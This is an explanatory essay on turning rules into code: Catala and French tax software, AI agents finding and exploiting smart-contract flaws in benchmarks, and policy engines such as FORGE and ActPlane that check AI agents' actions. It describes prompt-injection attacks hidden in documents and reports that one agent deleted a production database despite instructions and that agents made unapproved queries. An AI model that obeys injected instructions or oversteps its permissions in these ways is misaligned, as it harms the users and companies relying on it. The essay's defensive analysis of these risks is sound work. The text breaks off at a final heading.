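default:
    cap = $250,000

exception, if the couple file a joint return
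        and at least one spouse meets the ownership test
        and both spouses meet the residence test
        and neither has used this rule in the past two years:
    cap = $500,000
```

Take three sales, each with a profit of $300,000:

| Sellers | Does the exception apply? | Cap | Taxable profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single owner | No | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| A couple who both lived there for three years | Yes | $500,000 | $0 |
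| A couple of whom only one ever lived there | No | $250,000 | $50,000 |

(The statute has a further paragraph for couples like the last one, which leads to the same figure here.)

Without the word "exception", the program would contain two definitions of the cap, and both would apply to the couple who had both lived in the home. Catala would stop and report a conflict, because either the coder has made a mistake or the law contradicts itself. In many other languages, the later definition would replace the earlier one without warning.

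A conflict between rules appears only when someone runs a case that triggers it. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that automatically generated hundreds of thousands of cases for real French and American laws in less than seven hours of computing time. The tool can detect conflicts automatically, but it can't detect when the code calculates a wrong amount.

### Lawyers and programmers at one screen

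At French agencies, lawyers have traditionally written a long description of the rules in ordinary French, which programmers then turn into code, often without ever looking at the statute. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed lawyers and programmers at one large agency and learned that the description was often ambiguous, so the programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. Budget limits also reduced the number and quality of the test cases the lawyers wrote.

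With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together. They copy a paragraph of the law into the file, and the programmer writes the code for it directly underneath while the lawyer watches and raises objections. Then they go on to the next paragraph. The American rule made each pair settle points that its text leaves unstated. For example, they had to decide that "2 years" means 730 days, which the tax regulations support, and that the period of ownership does not have to overlap with the period of residence.

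The work is slow, and four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of the section on home sales, though that part includes the most common exceptions. The team also coded all of France's family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the social security code, in about 1,500 lines including the legal text. Their program and the official benefits simulator gave the same results on test cases. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the team read its source code, part of OpenFisca, and found an error that their tests had missed. The code applied an income limit to one-child families in France's overseas territories, although the law exempts them. OpenFisca's developers corrected the error.

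It is less certain that lawyers can check such code by reading it. The team showed the first part of the American rule to 18 French law students who had never programmed, and secretly reversed one comparison, so that "at least" became "at most" or the other way round. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but five of those seven had missed the error. The researchers consider this encouraging after a two-hour introduction. Practising specialists should do better, since the students were working with foreign tax law and had only minutes to read it, but a lawyer's approval is a weak safeguard unless the lawyer has also tried the program on real cases.

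### Choices hidden in French housing benefits

Housing benefits are a harder subject than family benefits, because reforms have accumulated since 1945 and there are now three schemes. *Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022) reports that the schemes pay about €18 billion a year to more than 5.5 million people.

The researchers could not get access to Cristal, the program that calculates these benefits, so they wrote their own version from the letter of the law and interviewed the ministry officials who draft it. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes the previously unnoticed small decisions they found in turning the law into a program as "micro-choices". Comparing outputs would probably not have revealed these, since a program can pass every test while relying on a choice that no official considered. But without Cristal's code, the researchers' method was better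 at showing where a programmer has to choose than what the agency's programmers had chosen.

Rounding shows how much such a choice can matter. If software rounded 5.5 million monthly payments down to a whole euro instead of to the nearest one, each recipient would lose about 50 cents a month on average, and the government would save about €33 million a year. That example is invented, but the income tax software has a real oddity of the same kind. Its rounding function adds 0.50005 before dropping the decimals, instead of the usual 0.5, so 10.49996 becomes 11. The effect on a tax bill is tiny, and there may be a good technical reason for using the larger number, but the 3,500-page tax code doesn't explain how the software rounds.

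### What the French tax authority uses now

In 2020 Merigoux and colleagues wrote that the DGFiP had approved Mlang and that all French returns would go through it within a few years. The software company OCamlPro later said it was developing a version for production. On 30 January 2026 the researchers' public copy of the code became a read-only archive, and at around the same time a copy appeared under the DGFiP's own account, according to code.gouv.fr, the French government's catalogue of public software. This looks like a handover, which is consistent with the DGFiP planning to rely on Mlang, but it does not establish that Mlang is already used to calculate taxes.

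Moving to Mlang would modernise the software that processes the M rules but leave the rules in place. The DGFiP also has a project to write the income tax rules themselves in Catala. Labels on the project's public task list separate legal questions from computing questions, mark items for the next joint session of lawyers and programmers, and record whether the DGFiP has approved each interpretation. They are not evidence that the Catala version has replaced any of the older code. Developers were still working on Catala itself in late May 2026.

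COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, objects in its review *Catala* that people who write Catala code usually have no legal authority to settle what a rule means, which is a problem if others treat their code as authoritative. The approval step partly answers this objection, because a tax authority has the power to adopt an interpretation and apply it. A court can still reject that interpretation, and then somebody has to change the code.

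### What the working systems have in common

The French income tax software applies mostly arithmetic rules, and the DGFiP updates it every year as the law changes. The written tax code remains the law, and a taxpayer who thinks the bill is wrong can complain to the tax office and then go to court. The tools in New Zealand and New South Wales are far smaller, but they also deal mostly with amounts and do not replace the written law.

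None of this guarantees a good result. Robodebt failed even though it applied a numerical test under a written statute and people could appeal. One difference is that French taxpayers can see and correct their figures before the software uses them, whereas Robodebt calculated debts from figures that many people had never confirmed. France has also had a failure with numerical rules. Soldiers' pay depends on 174 bonuses and supplements. One military spouse received a paycheck of three cents, and after three attempts to modernise the payroll software, the government scrapped the result. Merigoux and colleagues blame a complete disconnect between the contractors and the military statutes.

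Regularly updating coded rules is also harder than replacing old numbers with new ones. Bae tested coded versions of South Korea's rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized, using 10,901 annual statements in which listed companies disclosed their status. The main limits changed in 2015, but a transitional provision at the end of the amending decree let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018. Adding that provision to the code raised its agreement with the companies' disclosures from 83–86% to 89–90%, so a coder who updated only the main text would have misclassified hundreds of statements.

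### Whether drafting for machines narrows the law

Critics of rules as code worry less about mistakes than about how drafters will change a law to suit the computer that applies it. Suppose a statute requires unemployed people to take "reasonable steps" to find work. Software cannot assess that, so a drafter who wants the system to run by itself writes "20 applications a month". This is easy to code because it no longer tests whether someone's efforts were reasonable. A person could then comply by sending 20 hopeless emails but break the rule by spending three weeks preparing for one promising interview.

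COHUBICOL raises a similar concern that Catala might tempt governments to formalise areas of law that are necessarily too complex or ambiguous for the language. It adds that a statute's meaning and application depend on court decisions and fundamental rights as well as its text, so a coded version has to be updated as these change.

Supporters can answer that much of the law already runs as code, and does so badly. Mélès (2025), in *Logique et linguistique de l'informatisation du droit*, quotes the American law professor Sarah Lawsky, who argues that the government formalised tax law long ago and the only question is how to do it. In her view, the existing versions often oversimplify the law and hide the judgements of the people who wrote them. A precise rule also has advantages for the people it governs. A claimant who has sent 20 applications knows the benefit is safe, whether or not a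 caseworker finds the effort reasonable.

This answer is strong for income tax, where a drafter who writes for machines gives up little because the law already consists of amounts and conditions. It is weaker for laws that use a vague word on purpose. German hospitals, for example, may provide certain treatments only if they expect to reach a minimum number of cases, and health insurers can challenge a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Bae found that among hospital sites below the threshold, the share still entitled to provide the treatment rose from 34% to 64% over four years of decisions. A program that applied only the threshold would have been wrong about most of these sites by the end of that period. It could instead count the cases and refer every site below the threshold to a person, but that person would then decide nearly everything in dispute.

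## AI systems that find flaws in deployed smart contracts

Nobody can correct a mistake in an irrevocable smart contract, whereas France's tax authority can correct one in its tax software. Whoever finds the contract's mistake first may be able to take the money. Searching a contract for mistakes used to take a skilled person days, so attackers concentrated on contracts that held a lot of money, but AI agents can now do the search for a dollar or two per contract.

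### Old thefts repeated in simulation

Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025), working with the AI company Anthropic, built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an AI agent received the source code, a private copy of the blockchain and an hour to write a program that would profit by exploiting the contract. Ten models each had up to eight attempts per contract, and no attempt ran on a live blockchain.

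Together, the models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. They may have reproduced some of these thefts from their training data, because people had described them online before training ended. Of the 34 contracts robbed after training ended, three of the newest models together exploited 19, for up to $4.6 million in simulated money. Two flaws accounted for 92% of that value, so the total depends mostly on how much money a few contracts held.

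Real attackers had already shown that all of these contracts were flawed. To see whether agents could find new flaws, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The researchers could not reach the developer of either flawed contract. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by one flaw. Four days after the agents found the other, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

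### EVMbench and a harder test

OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released a broader benchmark, EVMbench, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three tasks: finding flaws in a contract's code, repairing them without breaking anything else, and exploiting them on a test blockchain. The 117 flaws came from 40 audits, mostly competitions in which independent reviewers look for mistakes. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. The agents did worse at defence, where the best scores were 41.5% for repair and 45.6% for detection, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

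These percentages are less reliable than they appear. The exploitation test used only 24 flaws, according to the security firm Cantina. OpenZeppelin (2026) noted that most of the audit reports were public before the models' training ended. It then examined some of the newer flaws and judged that four labelled "high severity" could not be exploited. One supposed attack relied on an arithmetic error that recent versions of the Solidity language block automatically.

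Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested agents on 22 real thefts that took place after all the models were released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the five agents in the exploitation test completed an attack on any of the 22 contracts. The researchers concluded that agents could not replace human judgement.

That result was out of date within about two months. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* on an updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts from after the models' training. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had supplied to cyber defenders instead of releasing generally, exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The total depends heavily on one contract, which belonged to a project called Truebit that had lost about $26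 million in the real theft.

Differences in test conditions probably explain part of the jump from none to all. SCONE-bench's original design gives an agent a million units of the blockchain's currency and counts the best of eight attempts. The agents in the March test had to arrange the tokens for each attack themselves.

### The largest benchmark

The largest of these benchmarks is from June 2026. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, collected 541 real thefts from nine blockchains, in which attackers had made about $1.1 billion. Agents work on a copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time, and for about a fifth of the contracts they have only low-level code to read. The strongest agent overall, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, had these results:

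| Task | What the agent receives | Cases | Score | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | The contract's address | 541 | 37.5% | $1.30 |
| Exploit it | Also the type of flaw and its location | 200 | 43.7% | $2.39 |
| Repair it | Also the transactions of the real attack | 94 | 23.4% | $2.31 |

The exploitation score is the average share of the real attacker's profit that the agent took, capped at 100% per case. It is not a success rate. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in total. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at a cost of 37 cents per case, so an attacker doesn't need the most expensive model.

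Remembering a theft from training seems to help models more with recognising the flaw than with exploiting it. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% on older thefts to 20.9% on those from 2025 onward, which the models could not have read about in training. Its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%.

Newer models would probably do better on all three tasks. In May, Mythos Preview produced complete attacks for 21 of 41 flaws on ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in browser software. OpenAI has since reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

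### Did AI help rob Truebit?

On 8 January 2026, an attacker took 8,535 ether from Truebit, a company that handles heavy computation for other blockchain projects. The Record put the loss at $26.44 million. Truebit had never published the source code of the contract, which had been running since 2021. The contract priced Truebit's tokens using numbers that could overflow, like a car's odometer returning to zero after its highest reading. This let the attacker buy tokens for almost nothing and sell them back for ether.

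BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis linked AI to four thefts from contracts with unpublished source code. The thefts, including one from Truebit, totaled $36.7 million over six months. Chainalysis reasons that developers can withhold the source code, but anyone can copy the low-level code from the blockchain. Decompiler software turns this code into a readable form, and a language model can then search thousands of contracts and rank them by how much an attacker might gain.

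This explains how AI could have helped, but is not evidence that it did. The most specific fact Chainalysis gives about the attacker is that the same address had taken five ether from another project, Sparkle, twelve days earlier. Chainalysis infers that the attacker was "methodically searching for vulnerabilities", which a patient person could have done with ordinary tools.

DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* describes the use of AI against Truebit as unconfirmed. Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn told the outlet it was likely, because AI makes pricing errors in old contracts easy to find. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken, another security firm, had seen identical attacks on many contracts at once. He considered this consistent with AI, but ordinary scripts can produce the same pattern.

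The May benchmark is some evidence that an AI did not carry out the January Truebit theft alone. Only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited Truebit in the test, and both came out after the theft. The earlier Anthropic models tested failed. If the attacker used AI, they probably guided it, made many more attempts or used another company's model. By late spring, an attacker would have needed much less skill.

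Contracts with unpublished source code also accounted for a small share of the losses. Attackers took more than $1 billion from contracts with published code over the same period, according to figures in MEXC's *Unverified Smart Contracts Increasingly Targeted In $36.7M Wave Of Crypto Exploits*.

### Why one audit is no longer enough

Developers have usually paid for an audit before launch and then left the code alone. Urrutia told DL News that "'Audited once' is no longer a serious security model". An audit shows what its reviewers could find with the tools they had at the time, but the people and programs examining the code improve afterward.

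Suppose a contract has a flaw that its auditors missed, and each year's new models have a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that someone finds it within ten years is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Nobody knows the real yearly chance for any contract. For a very short contract, such as a Uniswap pool, each search that finds nothing is evidence that the contract has no flaw.

Urrutia and Ajayi work for firms that sell security services, so they gain if developers pay for continuous checks. Gerrit Hall, who said that everybody should stop using DeFi because AI had made it too dangerous, has the same incentive as co-founder of the security company Firepan. The benchmark results are separate evidence for the advice about repeated audits, but they don't show that every DeFi service is unsafe.

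Defenders can use the same models before any money is at risk. In the test by Peng and colleagues, all or nearly all agents detected the flaw in six of the 22 contracts that attackers later robbed, so a cheap scan before launch might have prevented the thefts from those six. DL News reports that Octane Security used its AI tool to find a serious bug in Nethermind, one of the programs that run the Ethereum network. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits for defensive work with its models.

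Another hope is that AI will make formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, cheaper. It has been expensive because specialists have to write the specification and guide the proof. A language model can draft much of this, and conventional software can check the result, so nobody has to trust the model. Trail of Bits, a security firm, has released a tool that works in a similar way on a smaller problem. A model labels the quantities in a contract with their units, and the tool looks for mismatches, such as an amount in dollars added to an amount in tokens. When tested against findings from real audits, the tool caught 93% of the mistakes, compared with 50% for simple prompts.

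That is still far from proving a whole contract correct. Even a full proof would not have prevented MakerDAO's zero-bid sales unless someone had thought to specify that a sale must bring in a reasonable amount.

### What attackers can do more cheaply

Even with the same models, a defender needs to find more valuable flaws than an attacker does to cover the cost of searching. GPT-5 searched about 1,425 contracts for each new flaw it found, at a cost of $1,738 per flaw. An attacker who keeps all the money taken profits from any flaw worth more than that. A researcher who reports flaws in return for 10% of the money at risk would need one worth $17,380 to break even. If searching became ten times cheaper, the attacker could break even on a flaw worth about $174, while the researcher would still need one worth $1,738.

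A developer can check a single contract for a few dollars, so the difference matters most for old contracts that nobody looks after. Urrutia similarly argues that attackers can search forgotten code again whenever a better model appears.

Attackers can also tell more easily than defenders whether they have succeeded. An agent can simulate an attack, check whether it makes money, and keep trying until one does. A defender has to find every serious flaw, and OpenAI observed that agents sometimes stopped after finding one. Agents also raise false alarms that someone has to investigate, and most of these benchmarks do not penalise agents for them.

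Repairs are harder still, because the new code has to stop the attack and keep working for everyone else. In CyberChainBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its repairs also let ordinary transactions through. Most of the repairs locked everyone out, which could serve as an emergency pause, but the contract would then need a proper fix.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

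A fix is only useful if someone can install it. Huang and colleagues collected 541 thefts but had to leave 388 out of the repair task because the contracts lacked the usual upgrade mechanism. In most of these cases, a defender who had found the flaw first could not have replaced the code. The high number doesn't mean that attackers prefer contracts without the mechanism, since most contracts lack it.

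Truebit's contracts were upgradeable, according to Cantina, but this did not protect the project because the flaw was still there after almost five years. Public delays before an upgrade also become riskier when attackers have AI. If a project announces a repair a week in advance, an attacker can have a model compare the new code with the old and find the flaw before the repair takes effect. A project with such a delay therefore needs a way to pause the contract in the meantime.

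Making every contract upgradeable would give thieves more keys to steal. Trail of Bits reports that stolen private keys, including those to ordinary wallets, accounted for 43.8% of crypto hacks in 2024.

When someone finds a flaw in an irrevocable contract, its users can only withdraw their money. In December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, warned that BN254 was no longer secure. Several services use this piece of cryptography, including Tornado Cash, which relies on it to check that people are entitled to the money they withdraw. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time, and that one researcher saw a "material chance" that a single forged proof could empty it.

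The foundation did not explain the weakness, so the case is not evidence of what AI can find. Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of its contracts in 2020. That later helped its users win their case against US sanctions, but it also means nobody can now replace the flawed part. The foundation told users to withdraw over the coming weeks without rushing, but anyone who misses the warning will have money protected by a check that may no longer work.

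## Policy engines that check AI agents' actions

A company can usually correct a bad rule in its policy engine the same day, whereas nobody can replace the flawed part of Tornado Cash's contracts. But policy engines, like smart contracts, depend on programmers to turn someone's intention into code.

### From a proposed action to a payment

A language model cannot pay anyone by itself. It produces text that requests an action, and ordinary software carries the action out, which leaves room for a check in between. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, recommends a design that security engineers have long used for other software. It keeps the rules, the program that evaluates them and the checkpoint that enforces the result separate, so that a company can change a rule without touching the agent. Suppose a purchasing agent wants to buy $120 worth of paper:

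1. **Proposal.** The model writes a request to pay the supplier $120. No money has moved yet.
2. **Structured request.** The checkpoint intercepts the proposal and records who is acting, what the action is, whom it affects and details such as the amount.
3. **Decision.** The policy engine compares this record with the rules and returns "allow" or "refuse".
4. **Enforcement.** The checkpoint passes the request to the payment service or blocks it. In the better designs it also tells the agent why.

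The rule stays the same even if a persuasive email changes what the model proposes. But it covers only actions that go through the checkpoint. If the agent also has the password to the company's bank account, it can avoid the rule by paying through the bank's website.

Some commercial products include such checks. Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can match proposed actions against fixed patterns, according to *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Amazon's documentation for Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, has a guide to writing policies in natural language. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) cites this guide as an example of readable policies.

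### The $500 rule in Cedar

Amazon also released Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may do what. The company's instruction from earlier, "The agent may spend up to $500 a day with approved suppliers, except in an emergency", could look like this in Cedar:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"buyer",
    action == Action::"pay",
    resource in SupplierList::"approved"
)
when { context.paidToday + context.amount <= 50000 };   // in cents

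permit (
    principal == Agent::"buyer",
    action == Action::"pay",
    resource
)
when { context.emergency };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, so the company only has to list what it allows. Either rule is enough to permit a payment.

| Part of the instruction | Does it translate? | What Cedar still needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent" | Exactly | Nothing, if the agent's identity is reliable |
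| "up to $500" | Exactly | Nothing |
| "approved suppliers" | With an outside fact | A list that somebody maintains |
| "a day" | With an outside fact | A running total from another program |
| "except in an emergency" | No | Somebody's judgement, reduced to true or false |

Cedar does not store earlier requests, so another program has to add up the day's payments. That program also determines when midnight falls and whether refunds count. A manager who reviews these two rules will not see most of the choices the coder had to make in the earlier pseudocode, because those choices are now in the other program's code.

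Cedar still cannot check whether the person who set the "emergency" switch was right. Hospitals have a similar arrangement, usually called "break the glass", which Baracaldo describes. Normally only a patient's own doctors may open the chart, but an emergency room doctor treating the patient may open it too. The software can check that someone is an emergency room doctor more easily than it can define an emergency.

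### A model that drafts the rules

Writing such rules by hand is slow, and Mondl and colleagues, who work at the company Sondera, had language models do it. Their system takes an agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the organisation's written policy, and produces Cedar rules in a loop:

1. Software lists the actions and data fields that the agent's tools really have.
2. Gemini 3 Pro drafts a set of rules.
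3. Cedar's own tools look for syntax errors, fields that do not exist, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect. Any errors go back to the model, which gets up to three more attempts.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text, and then checks its own judgement in a second pass.

The third step is the only deterministic check on the model's draft. It can establish that a rule is valid Cedar, but whether the rule matches the policy's meaning still depends on a second model's assessment.

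The researchers tested the system in a single domain, medical records. They used MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in which agents look up and change patients' records. An earlier team had already written a safety policy of 88 rules for it, with GPT-5.2 drafting, and had coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues ran recordings of agents at work through their Cedar rules and counted how many runs the rules would have blocked:

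| Recorded runs | All runs blocked | Blocked among runs that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, basic tools | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, structured tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary tasks, hand-coded rules added | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Manipulative prompts, hand-coded rules added | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues take the high figures as evidence that their Cedar rules cover more of the policy. With the 23 hand-coded rules in force, the earlier team found no remaining violations of those rules, but the Cedar rules still flagged more than half of the runs.

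The ordinary tasks were legitimate, but the rules stopped nearly every run that tried to change a record. A system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The two rules that blocked most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before changing anything. A live agent might have responded to a refusal by asking for confirmation, but these runs were recordings, so the agent could not respond. The researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. They also write that the rules cannot block a run that only reads records, yet their totals imply that 94 of 216 such runs with structured tools failed the check.

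Some of the rules are stricter or more arbitrary than the policy. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a limit of 50 results per query. The policy required agents to check with the user before adding a duplicate entry, but the code forbids duplicates. Another rule lets the agent mark an order as urgent only if the user has asked for it, which the software checks by searching the user's messages for words such as "rush", "stat" and "asap". A doctor who writes "she can't wait until tomorrow" might not get the urgent order. Four of the policy's eight sections produced no Cedar rules, because they concern matters such as how the agent presents its clinical reasoning.

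Claude Opus 4.7 also copied some rules from the earlier team's software, because the policy text did not contain them. The experiment therefore shows that models can quickly produce a large set of valid rules, but it provides little evidence about whether a hospital could use them. The Queensland lawyers who coded the Copyright Act had to make the same kind of choices.

### Rules about what has already happened

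Many sensible rules depend on more than the current action. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document, and the document contains hidden instructions to email confidential plans to an outsider. The agent is allowed to read confidential files and send email, so a check on each action alone would find nothing wrong.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a policy engine called FORGE that keeps a record of which earlier events may have influenced each action. In plain words, its rule for this case is:

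```
block an email if
    it goes outside the company
    and it depends on a confidential file
    and it depends on an untrusted document
```

"Depends on" works through any number of steps, so a summary of a summary of the file still counts. To be cautious, FORGE treats everything in the model's conversation history as a possible influence on its next message. In a small test, an agent that had only an instruction not to leak data sent it to the attacker in all five trials. With the rule in force, the agent never leaked the data and still sent a harmless report every time.

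Rules about history can also enforce an order of steps. In a system that looks for links between drugs and health problems, agents were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before querying the US government's drug label database. They made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it, where all 15 answers were still correct. When FORGE blocked a query, the agent asked for approval and tried again, which helped raise the average running time from 59 to 67 seconds.

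FORGE also helped agents do better at customer service. Across three models, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE. The gain was largest where FORGE had blocked an action. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a booking against the airline's rules, the refusal steers it towards the right answer.

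The results were much less favourable on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads. The agent used GPT-4o, and in every version the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
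| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks which tools the agent may use | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE checks where each detail of an action came from | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE blocks important actions after any untrusted content | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

If a company gives this agent 1,000 tasks and attackers interfere with ten, one or two attacks succeed without FORGE. The version of FORGE that checks each detail prevents about 1.3 attacks on average but leaves about 211 more tasks unfinished. At those rates, it is worth using only if a successful attack does at least 160 times as much harm as an unfinished task. A stolen payroll would easily meet that threshold, but a misplaced calendar entry probably would not. If attackers interfered with half of the tasks, the threshold would fall to about 2.3 times.

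The results on the two benchmarks probably differ because the airline's rules describe a correct answer, while a rule about untrusted sources describes only where a danger might come from. Enforcing the airline's rules therefore brings the agent closer to the correct answer. But if a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the amount and the account number come from an untrusted source, so enforcing the rule can block a payment the user requested.

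GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may recover better from a refusal. Even so, the choice of rules made a large difference, since the agent finished nearly twice as many tasks when the same engine used the more selective rules.

### Which command runs the tests?

Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. They found 1,361 statements that required or forbade something. About 83% concerned something a computer could in principle observe, such as changing a file or running a command. The other 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning or style, such as explaining its reasoning before making a change.

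Most of the observable instructions were not ready to enforce, because only 26.4% named all the commands and files they referred to. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, and 9.4% depended on the current task. "Run the full test suite before committing" is clear to a programmer, but software can't check it unless someone specifies which command runs the tests. The software also has to record whether the tests passed and whether anybody has edited the code since.

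A second gap is between what an agent asks for and what the computer does. An agent can write a script that saves changes to the project, then ask to run it. An engine that examines only the agent's requests will check the request to run the script but may miss what the script does.

Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, addresses both problems. The agent reads the project and turns each instruction into a precise rule, since it can best find out which command runs the tests. The operating system then enforces the rule on every program the agent starts. An agent that writes its own rules could write weak ones, so the owner's rules load first and the agent can only add to them.

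In the main test, a coding agent worked through 114 situations that broke a rule and 76 that complied:

| System | Violations caught and corrected | Compliant runs wrongly obstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching on the agent's requests | 38 of 114 | 28 of 76 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 of 114 | 1 of 76 |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 of 114 | 18 of 76 |

Most of the improvement came from the explanations ActPlane gave the agent. Without them, ActPlane detected about as many violations, but the agent received only a generic error and usually did not correct itself. ActPlane also obstructed many more compliant runs when it gave explanations. The full system still missed or failed to correct 28 violations, about a quarter of the total.

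Of the 18 wrongful interventions, 17 came from rules that the model had translated too broadly. When the researchers showed the model what it had missed and let it revise the rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 missed violations correctly. Because the model had just seen those cases, this result doesn't show how well the revised rules would work on new ones or whether they would obstruct more legitimate work.

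### Asking the model nicely

A developer can also put a rule in the prompt and hope the model follows it. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her main example is an agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. An access rule outside the model could have prevented the deletion, because "do not delete this database" is precise and software can recognise a delete command.

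She sorts policies by how precise they are and recommends deterministic enforcement wherever the wording allows it. Software can block a list of forbidden words exactly, but detecting hateful speech takes a trained classifier, which will make mistakes. Flattery is even harder to detect, and nobody has a deterministic test for whether a chatbot is encouraging a user's delusions, so imperfect methods are the best available. In her view, machines cannot enforce privacy statutes such as the EU's GDPR until somebody breaks them down into narrower requirements.

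This advice is sound, but it can lead developers to the wrong rule. "Retrieve only what's needed" is too vague to enforce, and the limit of 50 results that replaced it is enforceable but is a different rule. A developer who follows the advice has to check that the more precise rule still serves the original purpose.

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, measured how often developers ask a model to follow a constraint instead of enforcing it in code. They examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent programs where the program calls a language model and uses its reply. The programs enforced 78% of their constraints in code, but 67% of the constraints on the prompt were only requests to the model. Code could easily have checked 268 of the requests. A stock-trading agent, for example, asked the model for at most eight indicators with exact names, but the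 program never counted them or compared the names with its list.

The checks that existed were also usually incomplete. For each call, an AI agent that could not see the code listed the constraints the program needed, and human reviewers examined the list. Code checked the input and the reply at 82% of the calls, but only 5.3% met every constraint on the list. The typical program checked that a reply had the right format, but not that the action in it was one the program had offered.

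The 5.3% figure makes the risk look worse than it is, because most of the gaps could not cause a security problem, and other analysts might have made shorter lists. After screening, 60 underlying weaknesses that could do harm remained, and the researchers triggered 38 of them in tests. A small change to the code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and removed the weakness completely in 23.

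A recurring fault was that checks approved actions when the checks themselves had failed. A program that uses a model to check whether an action is safe should refuse the action if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, but some programs treated such replies as approval.

### Blocking too much

A policy engine that refuses actions whenever something goes wrong is safer, but it also stops legitimate work. Mondl and colleagues report from their field tests that overly strict rules lead developers to switch off the protection entirely.

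Wrongly blocking an action can also be dangerous. Baracaldo imagines a company with one policy that forbids an agent to send email and another that requires it to alert an emergency contact if a user threatens self-harm. An engine that always gives prohibitions priority would block the alert. That rule is a good default for payments, but someone has to identify exceptions like this one before the agent encounters them.

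More precise information about what an action does can reduce the problem. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine, developed largely at Google DeepMind, that runs each command in a disposable copy of the computer's files. The engine observes what the command changes and where it tries to send data, then keeps or discards the result. It wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one coding benchmark and 5.0% on another, and blocked every attack it could track. These figures exclude runs involving anything the engine could not follow in detail, such as database queries.

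However, if a program reads a confidential file and then writes a second file, Tether has to assume that the confidential data went into the second file, even if the program wrote only the date. This prevents leaks, but it can also stop someone from sending a harmless file.

Another approach is to test rules on legitimate work before using them. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to draft the rules and records of harmless tasks to find the ones that are too strict. A solver, software that searches systematically for counterexamples, checks the rules against stated security requirements, and administrators confirm them. The rules then stay fixed while the agent works.

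The solver's result covers only the rules, not the facts they use. A language model supplies some of those facts while the agent is running, such as whether a payment detail came from an untrusted source. If the model is wrong, the engine applies the rules to a false fact, as a smart contract does when an oracle reports a wrong price.

Wrongful blocking is easy to overlook because safety tests usually count the attacks an engine stopped. On 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that invited unsafe behaviour, ActPlane prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent would have behaved safely anyway.

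### Rules that the owner can replace

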